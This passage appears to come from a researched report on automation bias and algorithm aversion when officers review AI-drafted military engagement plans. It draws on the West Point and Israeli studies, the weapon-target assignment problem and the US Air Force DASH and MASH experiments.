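The head start can be justified. Each piece of evidence changes the odds that the plan is correct by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a head start of six steps amounts to odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. Those odds are about right for a machine whose plans are correct 92% of the time. For a machine that is correct 96% of the time, the right head start is about eight steps, and the reviewer then approves 44% of wrong plans.

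Out of 1,000 plans, the first machine gets about 81 wrong, and the reviewer approves 16 of those. The second gets about 38 wrong, and the reviewer approves 17. The second machine makes about half as many errors, but the reviewer approves about as many wrong plans, because he or she still approves at the same level of confidence and now needs less evidence to reach it. To approve fewer wrong plans with the better machine, the reviewer would have to require more confidence than before.

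The model assumes that the reviewer takes in every piece of evidence correctly. Real reviewers may do worse, since some students opened the right readings but could not report them.

### When a check is worth making

A reviewer who skips a check is not necessarily biased. Checking takes time, during which the launcher might move or fire, and most plans from a good machine are right. A simple rule weighs these against each other. The reviewer should check when

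q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the plan is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss if a wrong plan goes ahead, and c is the cost of the delay, in the same units as L.

Suppose a check has a 0.7 chance of catching a wrong plan (d), carrying out a wrong plan does 100 units of harm (L), and the delay from checking does 1 unit (c). If one plan in 50 is wrong, the expected benefit of checking is 0.02 × 0.7 × 100 = 1.4, which is more than the harm from the delay. If one plan in 100 is wrong, the benefit is 0.7 and the check is not worth the delay. The break-even point is about one wrong plan in 70. A reviewer who skips the check is therefore relying on the machine reasonably if one plan in 100 is wrong, but checking too little if one in 50 is, whether or not this particular plan turns out to be right.

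The reviewer has to use the value of q for the plan at hand. If the software is wrong once in 100 plans overall but once in 10 when it identifies vehicles through haze, a reviewer who uses the average will skip checks in the haze cases, where they matter most.

Researchers often call deference a bias without using a benchmark of this kind, and some of their results look different with one. A radiologist who rates only about 80% of mammograms correctly, even with correct suggestions, has some reason to defer to a system that seems to have been right ten times in a row, so deferring could be a sensible response to misleading experience. The radiologists could also see the image, but how much it should have outweighed the suggestion depends on how clear it was, which the percentages do not show.

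Skitka's students had less excuse for not checking. The gauges were on the same screen and always right, so a glance would almost certainly reveal a wrong instruction. The students believed that the computer gave a wrong instruction about 18% of the time. By their own estimate, a glance was worthwhile unless the effort outweighed about 18% of the loss from an error. Their best defence is that they personally lost nothing from an error, but a commander could not use that defence.

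Manzey and colleagues used a benchmark based on Moray and Inagaki's idea of "eutactic" monitoring, which means checking neither too little nor too much. They worked out which readings each diagnosis required, but counted every skipped reading as a shortfall, however much effort it would have taken to open. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which also required them to run tests on the system. Some of that decline could be reasonable, because the complex faults took more effort to verify.

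The students who looked without seeing did decide to check, as the rule would recommend, but their checks were unlikely to find anything. If d falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the benefit of checking when one plan in 50 is wrong falls from 1.4 to 0.6, which is too little to justify delaying the strike. Telling reviewers to check more often would therefore not help unless they also checked more carefully.

The rule leaves out the harm that a check can do. Suppose checking also leads the reviewer to refuse one sound plan in 20, at a loss of 10 each time. When one plan in 50 is wrong, these refusals reduce the benefit of checking by 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.49, from 1.4 to 0.91, which no longer outweighs the loss from the delay. The rule also treats each plan separately. A reviewer who discovers one error may examine later plans more carefully, so an occasional check can be worthwhile even when it would not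 be justified for that plan alone.

Putting numbers into the rule is harder still, because a headquarters seldom knows q or d, and people will disagree about how to compare the loss of a family with the escape of a launcher. L can matter more than anything else in the calculation. If a commander sets L at 10,000 instead of 100 because there may be families in the lorry, the check is worth making even if only one plan in 7,000 is wrong. The commander could then justify skipping it only if the delay would do great harm.

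## Whether military training reduces the error

Most participants in these experiments were students who would never have to approve a strike. Officers train for years to make decisions under pressure, which might make them more careful with a machine's advice, but they also learn to act fast and rely on their equipment, which might make them less careful. The closest thing to a direct test compares American cadets with civilians and builds on an earlier survey of the general public.

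### A survey in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. Participants practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden.

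After most of these answers, the participant received advice and could keep or change the answer. The adviser was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, however well tested the adviser was described as being. Because there were only two possible answers, the advice was no more accurate than guessing at random, but the participants could not know this.

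Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. If the pattern applies to officers, a short introduction to AI could make them rely on it more, and only a longer education would make them more discerning.

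This curve is weak evidence for that conclusion. It combines changes made on wrong advice with changes made on right advice, so the fall at the upper end could partly reflect people ignoring good advice. People who can program may also differ from the rest in other ways that affect how they take advice. Very few participants were real experts, with only 25 of 9,016 getting full marks on both questions about AI.

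Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from the public. The next study tested that assumption.

### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that educates future US Army officers. They recruited by emailing 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course and offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the participating cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

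A participant made a commission error by changing a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice. These errors were counted in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of the trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
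| Adjusted probability of the error when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last two rows describe the same behaviour but divide by different numbers of trials. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, or 1,180 in all, and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. The 516 trials therefore seem to be all the easy rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The same calculation works for the civilians. About half of these trials offered no opportunity for the error because the AI's advice was right. The last row uses only trials in which the AI was wrong, which roughly doubles the rates. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

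The last row is more useful to a commander who wants to know how often reviewers will approve a machine's wrong plans. The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% depend on how often the machine is wrong, and few headquarters would buy software that is wrong half the time.

Even the higher rates probably understate the problem, because they seem to include trials in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. In those trials, the participant had no right answer to abandon. The cadets probably had fewer such trials because they did better in practice. If so, they had more opportunities to make the error and still made it less often.

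The difference between the groups is fairly convincing. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians, and the analysis accounts for each person contributing several trials. But the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, so its exact size is uncertain.

### The figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report on algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice from the AI. Cadets showed it in 229 of 516 trials (44%) and civilians in 718 of 1,592 (45%). Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, and that whatever made the cadets less prone to automation bias did not protect them from algorithm aversion.

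The counts are hard to reconcile with this reading. If the AI was right in half of the 516 trials, the cadets received correct advice about 258 times. To reject it 229 times, they would first have had to misidentify the aircraft in at least 89% of those trials. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have given 50%. The civilians would have had to misidentify the aircraft about 90% of the time.

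The most likely explanation is that the count includes trials in which the participant was right, the AI agreed and the participant sensibly kept the answer. The study's appendix does not give the breakdown needed to check this. If it is correct, the similarity between the groups means very little, because half of the advice was right and people seldom changed their answers, so any group would score a little under 50%.

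The true rates could be quite different. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, they would have received correct advice that contradicted them about 59 times and rejected it about 30 times, a rate of about 50%. The same assumption gives a rate of about 80% for the civilians. These estimates are fragile because the practice rounds had no time limit. If the cadets' accuracy fell to 65% under time pressure, their rejection rate would be about two-thirds. The study therefore leaves open whether cadets are more or less averse to AI than civilians, and whether aversion is more common than automation bias.

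### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education may explain their lower error rate, but accept that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and making decisions with it. The cadets scored 0.41 on a 0-to-1 index of AI background, and the civilians scored 0.25.

However, AI background did not predict who made the error once the analysis controlled for group. If learning about AI were what protected the cadets, better-informed people within each group should have made fewer errors. The index may be too crude to show this, since it counts things like having heard of AI in the news. Or the cadets' advantage may have come from something else, such as general military training or the kind of person West Point admits.

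Skill at the task could also explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The civilians identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own guess to the computer's answer. The cadets knew more, so they had more reason to keep their own answers. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, which did not significantly predict the error, but a score based on five aircraft is a rough measure of skill.

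The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is a good answer for the identification itself, but people's readiness to believe an AI may have changed over those years. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy. Testing cadets before and after the AI training, with some randomly assigned to take it later, would separate the effect of the training from these differences.

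The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated reliance. But the advice was no better when the description was more impressive, so the cadets were responding to a claim about the adviser's quality, which is sensible if the claim is true. A headquarters that teaches its officers to rely on well-tested software must also make sure that the tests resemble the conditions in which the officers will use it.

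### From aircraft to engagement plans

The cadets were about 22 years old and had not yet commanded anyone. Senior officers have more experience, but they may have less practice with software and more staff to check for them. The task was also much simpler than reviewing a plan, because it involved one aircraft with two possible labels, and in the easier rounds a single picture contained all the evidence.

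Participants in the experiment also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a commander usually sees the recommended plan first (asking for a judgment beforehand is one possible design remedy). Participants had to change their own answer to follow bad advice, but a commander can make the same error simply by approving what is on the screen. The cadets' 8.3% may therefore be too low an estimate for officers reviewing plans, even if the aircraft task were equally difficult.

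The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants had no second chance to answer when they received no advice. A cadet who rejects a wrong label might still overlook a new clinic that is missing from the software's list of protected sites.

### What officers say about trusting AI

Some studies of serving officers ask what they would trust instead of observing what they do. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate senior officers. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which describes imaginary systems and varies several of their features at once to estimate how much each feature contributes to people's trust. A summary in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, apparently of the same survey, puts the number of features at nine. They covered how the military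 would use the system, what would result and who would oversee it.

The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left a human some control and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members were generally doubtful about teaming with machines in an imagined war against a major power.

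Lushenko argues that the survey contradicts claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. It does show that these officers hold discriminating views. But people often defer without noticing, and they can do so despite having sceptical opinions, like the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Officers may also give the answers they think their profession expects, and Lushenko acknowledges that this pressure is likely to be strong in the military.

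The West Point cadets were more sceptical of AI than the civilians. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while the civilians tended to agree. Yet attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who followed the wrong advice, so a headquarters could not use a questionnaire like this one to identify officers likely to approve a bad plan.

Trust does seem to affect how much people use automation under some conditions. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), a US Air Force thesis, describes a simulated command task that varied people's trust in the automation and their workload. People who trusted the automation more used it more, but the results suggested that a heavy workload weakened this relationship. If that holds in a headquarters, an officer's trust in the software will be least useful for predicting reliance on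 it when there are many plans to review.

### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a decision-support system for military targeting. It reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support* (August 2026).

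Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming that commanders will rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations. He also warns against reading too much into a single study.

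The study is good evidence against the common claim that military personnel will accept a target more readily because a computer proposed it. At least in an experiment, they appear to accept it less readily. The study also used far more military participants than the West Point study, and a task much closer to approving an engagement plan.

But comparing approvals by source does not show whether people catch wrong recommendations. Suppose an officer reviews 100 strikes proposed by human analysts and 100 proposed by software, with ten wrong ones in each group. The officer approves 80 of the analysts' strikes and 70 of the software's, but is no better than chance at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. On average, eight of the analysts' wrong strikes and seven of the software's go ahead. The officer would seem averse to the algorithm, yet the approvals would be nominal in both cases.

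The participants' preference was also not obviously a mistake, though the term "algorithm aversion" implies that it was. Their caution might have been justified if they had reason to believe that human analysts were more reliable, or better at judging who else was in a building. The aversion was strongest where a wrong strike would kill many civilians, which is where extra caution makes the most sense.

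If more information leads people to approve more of the machine's strikes, the result is similarly ambiguous. Their judgment has improved if the additional approvals go to sound strikes, but if approvals rise equally for sound and unsound strikes, the information has only made people more willing to approve. An experiment can distinguish the two only if it includes recommendations that the researchers know to be wrong, as the West Point study did.

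### Practice with a machine that fails

The training method with the most direct evidence is to let people see the machine make mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested it with 24 people who diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system with an automated aid. Those who experienced some of the aid's failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still incompletely. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who checked least, but the experiment had too few participants to estimate reliably how much the training reduced such errors.

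The later life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues had more participants and a clearer result. Seeing an early failure cut the number who followed a wrong diagnosis from nine in 44 to two. At those rates, reviewers who had never seen the software fail would approve about six of 30 wrong engagement plans, and reviewers who had seen it fail would approve one or two. Engagement plans are harder to check than those diagnoses, so a headquarters should not count on an improvement of this size.

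Experiencing a failure seems to reduce the error more than a warning does. Skitka's students followed most of the computer's wrong instructions even though they had been warned. A lecture on automation bias may have the same weakness. An exercise in which an officer approves a strike on a decoy and then sees the imagery that should have prevented it would be closer to what worked in the experiments.

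The choice of failures shown in training probably matters. An officer who has seen the software mistake a lorry for a launcher may check vehicle labels more closely but not think to question a fuel reading. If an exercise contains far more errors than the real system makes, officers may also learn to reject sound plans. Instructors can detect this by including plenty of correct plans and counting how many the trainees reject.

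There is much less evidence on whether the effect lasts. In the life-support experiment, the extra checking lasted to the end of sessions of up to two hours. That does not show whether officers will still check properly months after training, when the software has seemed to be right all that time. The West Point study does not show this either, because it tested the cadets once, while they were still at the academy.

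The effect of training may fade. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that judgment is a habit, which officers lose if they repeatedly let a machine deliberate for them. Both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, and they want military education to include training against overreliance. They draw on Aristotle and offer no measurements of officers losing this ability. If they are right, a good course at the start of a career would not be enough, because daily work would gradually undo it. A military could check this by giving officers the same test, containing plans known to be wrong, at the end of a course and again after six months with the software, and comparing those who had refresher exercises with those who had none.

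## Why a composed plan is harder to check than a single recommendation

A reviewer can often check a single recommendation by looking at one piece of evidence. The West Point cadets, for example, had a picture of the aircraft. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and someone looks at the video, sees no weapon and does not act on the flag.

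An engagement plan combines many recommendations, and each pairing of weapon and target can look reasonable even when the combination is poor. A reviewer cannot judge the plan from a single picture and has to compare it with others that the software could have proposed.

### The assignment problem

Operations researchers call the core of this task the weapon-target assignment problem. In its standard form, the software looks for the plan that minimises

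Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here *i* stands for a weapon and *j* for a target. Vⱼ is the value of destroying target *j*, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon *i* destroys it. xᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan sends weapon *i* to target *j* and 0 if it does not. (If *i* stands for a type of weapon, xᵢⱼ is the number of that type sent, up to the number available.)

The term 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that the target survives the weapon. A weapon sent elsewhere has no effect on the product, because any number to the power of zero is 1. Π multiplies the terms for all the weapons, which gives the chance that the target survives everything sent to it, assuming the weapons succeed or fail independently. Σ adds up the results for all the targets. The total is the value the enemy can expect to have left, so a lower score is better.

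A headquarters that assigns each of ten weapons to one of ten targets can choose among ten billion (10¹⁰) plans. Looking at all of them, at one per second, would take about 317 years. In the Tomahawk matrix, by contrast, the operator chose one missile from a single column.

A reviewer can check ten pairings one at a time for a protected building or a missile without enough fuel, and doesn't have to find the best of the ten billion plans. But whether a weapon suits a target also depends on where else the weapon could go, and a reviewer cannot see that from the pairing alone.

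### Two weapons and two targets

Suppose destroying target 1 is worth 10 and destroying target 2 is worth 6. Weapon A destroys them with probability 0.8 and 0.6, and weapon B with probability 0.7 and 0.3. The best plan sends A to target 2 and B to target 1, which minimizes the expected surviving target value at 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.4 = 5.4. A is the better weapon against both targets, but its advantage is much larger against target 2.

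Now suppose that B's data link is degraded, which halves its probabilities, and that the software does not know this.

| Plan | Score the software calculates | True score with B degraded |
|---|---|---|
| A to target 2, B to target 1 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| A to target 1, B to target 2 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Both to target 1 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Both to target 2 | 11.7 | 12.0 |

The software still recommends the first plan, which is now worse than the reverse pairing. The reviewer sees the same two pairings and score of 5.4 as when the link is working.

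If someone in the headquarters knows about the degraded link, a review could in principle catch the error, but the reviewer would also have to realise that the link affects the choice of pairing. The reverse pairing becomes better once B has lost about 15% of its effectiveness, and the plan does not show that threshold. If A had the degraded link instead, the software's plan would still be best. A reviewer who is told that a link is down therefore cannot tell whether the plan is wrong until somebody redoes the calculation.

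Common sense does not help much either. A reviewer who believes that the best weapon should go to the most valuable target would reject the software's plan in both situations without checking it, and would be right only when B's link is degraded. A reviewer who has learned that the software's odd-looking pairings usually turn out to be sound would approve the plan in both, also without checking it.

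### The hidden objective

The score also depends on value judgments that the reviewer may not share. Somebody set the value of target 2 at 6, but if the commander would set it at 3, the best plan with both links working is to send both weapons to target 1. The reviewer cannot work out the assumed values from the pairings, because many different values lead to the same pairings.

The formula also has no term for harm to people nearby or the cost of a weapon. Planners can add such terms or forbid certain pairings, but the reviewer then needs to know about these changes. Wood and Rebera argue that designers cannot train a targeting system on every factor that might affect a decision to use lethal force. A system may correctly identify someone as a lawful target and still miss a reason not to attack.

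They also point out that a system may have too many parts for people to examine in practice, even if they could understand it in principle. They are writing about large machine-learning models and regard rule-based software as generally transparent. But an assignment problem can be hard to examine for much the same reason, even though its formula fits on one line. Ten weapons and ten targets require 100 probabilities and ten values, and one outdated number can change the plan. An explanation of the plan could reveal some of these inputs, but explanations also have problems.

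### Options the reviewer never sees

A reviewer might discover a bad assumption by asking why the software rejected another plan, but the display may not show the other plans. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) argues that software can settle a decision by filtering out the alternatives before the commander sees them. The paper distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight.

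Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras. A role-player left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered, and the system gave that camera's feed a low priority. An analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor suggested that he had left, and then recognised his uneven gait.

This is one anecdote in an opinion article, but the distinction is useful. Telling commanders to be more sceptical won't help them choose an option they don't know exists. Talbert wants military doctrine to require some systems to show competing options, even if this slows the review. The distinction is less sharp than he suggests, because the analyst could still reach the footage. If an alternative plan is one click away and nobody opens it, the filtering and the reviewer's failure to look both contribute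 to the error.

Showing the alternatives may not be enough. In the worked case, a display of the two highest-scoring plans would include the right one, but in second place with a score of 6.2. The software would have calculated both scores from the same wrong probabilities for B, so the reviewer would need a reason from outside the display to prefer the second plan.

Experienced people may also accept a poor plan instead of finding a better one. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy gave airline pilots different versions of software for rerouting a flight in progress. Pilots whose version proposed a poor plan tended to accept it.

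A route is also a composed plan, since a detour around a storm affects fuel use and arrival time. The participants were professionals working on a familiar kind of problem, so inexperience is a less likely explanation than it was for the students in other experiments. Commanders have different tasks, software and staff, so the study cannot show how often they would do the same.

### One approval for many pairings

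When a reviewer can only approve or refuse the whole plan, they have to weigh doubts about one pairing against the benefit of all the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each sound pairing gains 1 unit and each wrong one loses 5. A reviewer judging a single pairing would refuse it if the chance that it was wrong exceeded one in six. If the same pairing were in a plan with nine sound ones, the reviewer would approve the plan even if that pairing was certainly wrong, because approval gains 9 − 5 = 4 units and refusal gains nothing.

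A commander could not defend that trade if the tenth pairing would kill the families in the covered lorry. But most doubts are less clear than that, and a reviewer who might have investigated a doubtful pairing on its own can easily approve it as part of a good plan.

Bundling pairings into a plan also changes what an accuracy figure means. If 97% of pairings are sound and errors occur independently, about 26% of ten-pairing plans contain at least one wrong pairing. When a plan contains exactly one, a reviewer who spot-checks three of the ten pairings at random has a 30% chance of looking at it. A headquarters told that its software is "97% accurate" therefore needs to ask whether the figure refers to pairings or to whole plans.

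The reviewer may not have the expertise to judge every part of the plan. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the Air Force's experiments with planning software, as saying that an air battle manager has no authority to use a space or cyber capability but prepares such options for the general to decide. The general's single approval could then cover an air strike, satellite support and a cyberattack, and few generals know all three fields well.

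### Changing one pairing

An obvious remedy is to let the reviewer remove the doubtful pairing and approve the rest. In the worked case, this makes the result worse. If the reviewer learns about B's link and cancels its attack, target 1 survives untouched and the score rises from 8.9 to 12.4. Sending B to target 2 gives 12.0. To get the best result, 7.1, the reviewer has to move A as well, although nothing is wrong with A. (Cancelling the attack does save a weapon, but the formula gives no credit for that.)

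With ten weapons, the replacement may be one already assigned to another target, which then needs a replacement of its own. Real plans have further dependencies. The U.S. Air Force quotes Ohlund's example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each requiring different support, such as refuelling and suppression of air defences. If the reviewer changes the direction, the tanker may be in the wrong place.

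The reviewer can have the software calculate a new plan, but this may change pairings the reviewer has already checked. And unless someone enters the fault in B's link, the software will probably recommend the same plan again.

### What happened in the DASH experiments

The Air Force began the DASH series of two-week experiments in April 2025 and held DASH-2 that summer. According to the Department of War, six companies and one military team first watched crews match weapons to targets without software, then built tools for the job. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality.

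Accounts of how much faster the machines were than humans differ by a factor of 25. Breaking Defense calculates from Major General Robert Claude's figures that the software produced plans at 400 times the human rate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives ten seconds for one machine plan and 16 minutes for one human plan, a factor of 96. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes an Air Force statement that the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast. The figures may measure different things, such as the number of plans per minute and the time a crew took to get a recommendation, but the accounts do not explain the differences.

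They also give different impressions of the software's quality. The official release put it on a par with people, but days later Claude told reporters that some of its plans might not work. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives more detail on his example, in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. This is the same kind of fault as the degraded link. The pairing looks normal, and the reviewer will find the error only by checking the weather report against how the weapon finds its target.

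Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A reviewer keeping up with one tool would have had about 0.6 seconds to read each solution. Collins reports that the tools ranked their solutions by the situation and the commander's intent. A reviewer would have to rely on that ranking to decide which plans to look at, and might never see most of them.

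In the autumn of 2025, DASH-3 moved from matching weapons to composing longer plans. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. The Air Force rated 97% of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48% of the human plans. It says the software took less than a minute and was "up to 90% faster" than people, but the crews took 19 minutes, so finishing in less than a minute would be a reduction of about 95%.

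Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress, gave them unfamiliar problems and had them read about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the data and translated the written guidance for its software. Composing these plans was only one of 13 steps towards a plan a unit could execute, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

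The comparison also favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. A headquarters that bought one of the other tools might get much worse plans.

Breaking Defense says that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but the official release does not name the judges, give criteria for "viable and tactically valid", or say whether the judges knew which plans came from software. If they did know, their expectations could have raised or lowered the ratings. The gap between 97% and 48% is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but the exact figures deserve less confidence than their precision suggests.

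The DASH-3 results do not show that developers had fixed the weather problem from DASH-2, because the simulation did not fully include weather and staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output from the AI, but a plan with no invented facts can still fail to account for cloud over a target.

Officers who used the tools described plans that needed more work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen called some of them "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point, and said this increased her trust in the software. Her trust is reasonable if the crew can find and fix the other 20% without disrupting the rest of the plan, but her comment does not show how often they could.

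In May 2026, the Air Force combined three planning steps in an experiment called MASH. According to Henley, one tool recommended what actions to take against a target, another ranked the capabilities that could carry out each action, and a third built a plan around the highest-ranked pairs of actions and capabilities by adding the necessary support. An error in the first tool's output could lead the other two to produce a detailed plan for the wrong action. A reviewer who saw only the finished plan might have to trace the error back through three companies' software.

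The screen looked the same whichever company's tools were running. This made the system easier to use, but a crew could find it harder to learn which tools make more mistakes unless the display identifies the tool behind each recommendation.

The participants in MASH were both users and evaluators, and gave feedback to developers who sat behind them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for the experiment reported a marked improvement in the number and quality of plans in the second week. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but could complete five or six in that time with the tool. The team also had a week's practice by then, which may account for some of the gain. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the data was still being analyzed.

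In the series' latest experiment, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, quotes the laboratory's lead as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's mental resources. Crews could use those resources to check the plans more closely, but Sochia's account suggests they may also use them to complete more tasks.

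The official releases on DASH-2, DASH-3 and MASH report how quickly people and software produced plans, and in some cases how good the plans were. They do not report how many of the software's unsound plans the crews recognised. The Air Force could find out by mixing plans that its judges have already rejected into the plans it gives new crews to review.

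## Time, workload and the number of plans per reviewer

When software drafts a plan in seconds, the reviewer becomes the slowest part of the process. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Much depends on how long the reviewer has, which several things can limit. A decision may have a deadline, for example because the launcher will move in ten minutes. Other work, such as messages from a superior, may compete for the reviewer's attention. Plans may also arrive faster than the reviewer can examine them and form a queue. A busy headquarters often has all of these problems at once, but experimenters have mostly studied them separately.

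### A deadline on one decision

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested whether people rely more on software when time is short. Their 16 participants, mostly MIT students, planned a strike by pairing Tomahawk missiles with missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission, and there were too few missiles to cover every mission. Participants could make the pairings by hand or ask the software for a complete plan. The software's plan always met the equipment requirements but was usually not the best possible.

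Participants had five minutes for each of two scenarios. In one, an order arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the mission priorities, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan. The odds of making more calls to the software were twice as high in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither the quality of the finished plans nor the sequences of steps participants used to build them changed significantly.

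The deadline may not have caused the extra calls. The new order also gave participants a second plan to make, and someone making two plans has more occasions to ask for help, even with plenty of time. A cleaner test would give everyone the same order and vary only the time left afterwards.

The software also never broke an equipment requirement, so the study measured how much participants relied on it, not whether they accepted wrong plans. Some participants may have relied on it too little. The participant with the best score under pressure used the software after the new order and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think clearly.

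In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people under a deadline handle advice that is sometimes wrong. They gave 485 participants reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, along with a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. About half of the participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the rest had no time limit.

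Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, cites this work as showing that the limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. But the time-pressure experiment itself found no increase in how often people followed wrong advice:

| When participants consulted the chatbot | No time limit | 30 seconds |
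|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The tripling comes from an analysis that pools three experiments. It compares people who followed wrong advice with people who rejected it and also solved the puzzle. The odds ratio is 3.19, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. In the pooled data, the time limit cut the share of successful rejections by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. It raised the share of people who rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong by about 8 points, to 13.8%. That leaves an increase of only about 4 points in the share who followed the wrong advice, to 80%. (This is higher than the 72.3% in the table, perhaps because the two analyses treat people who ran out of time differently.)

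Most of the tripling therefore comes from people who resisted the chatbot but had too little time to work out the answer. For a reviewer, that might not be a failure, because an officer who refuses a wrong plan prevents a wrong strike even without a better plan to offer. But if refusing the plan lets an enemy launcher fire, the officer also needs a replacement plan, and the deadline makes it harder to find one.

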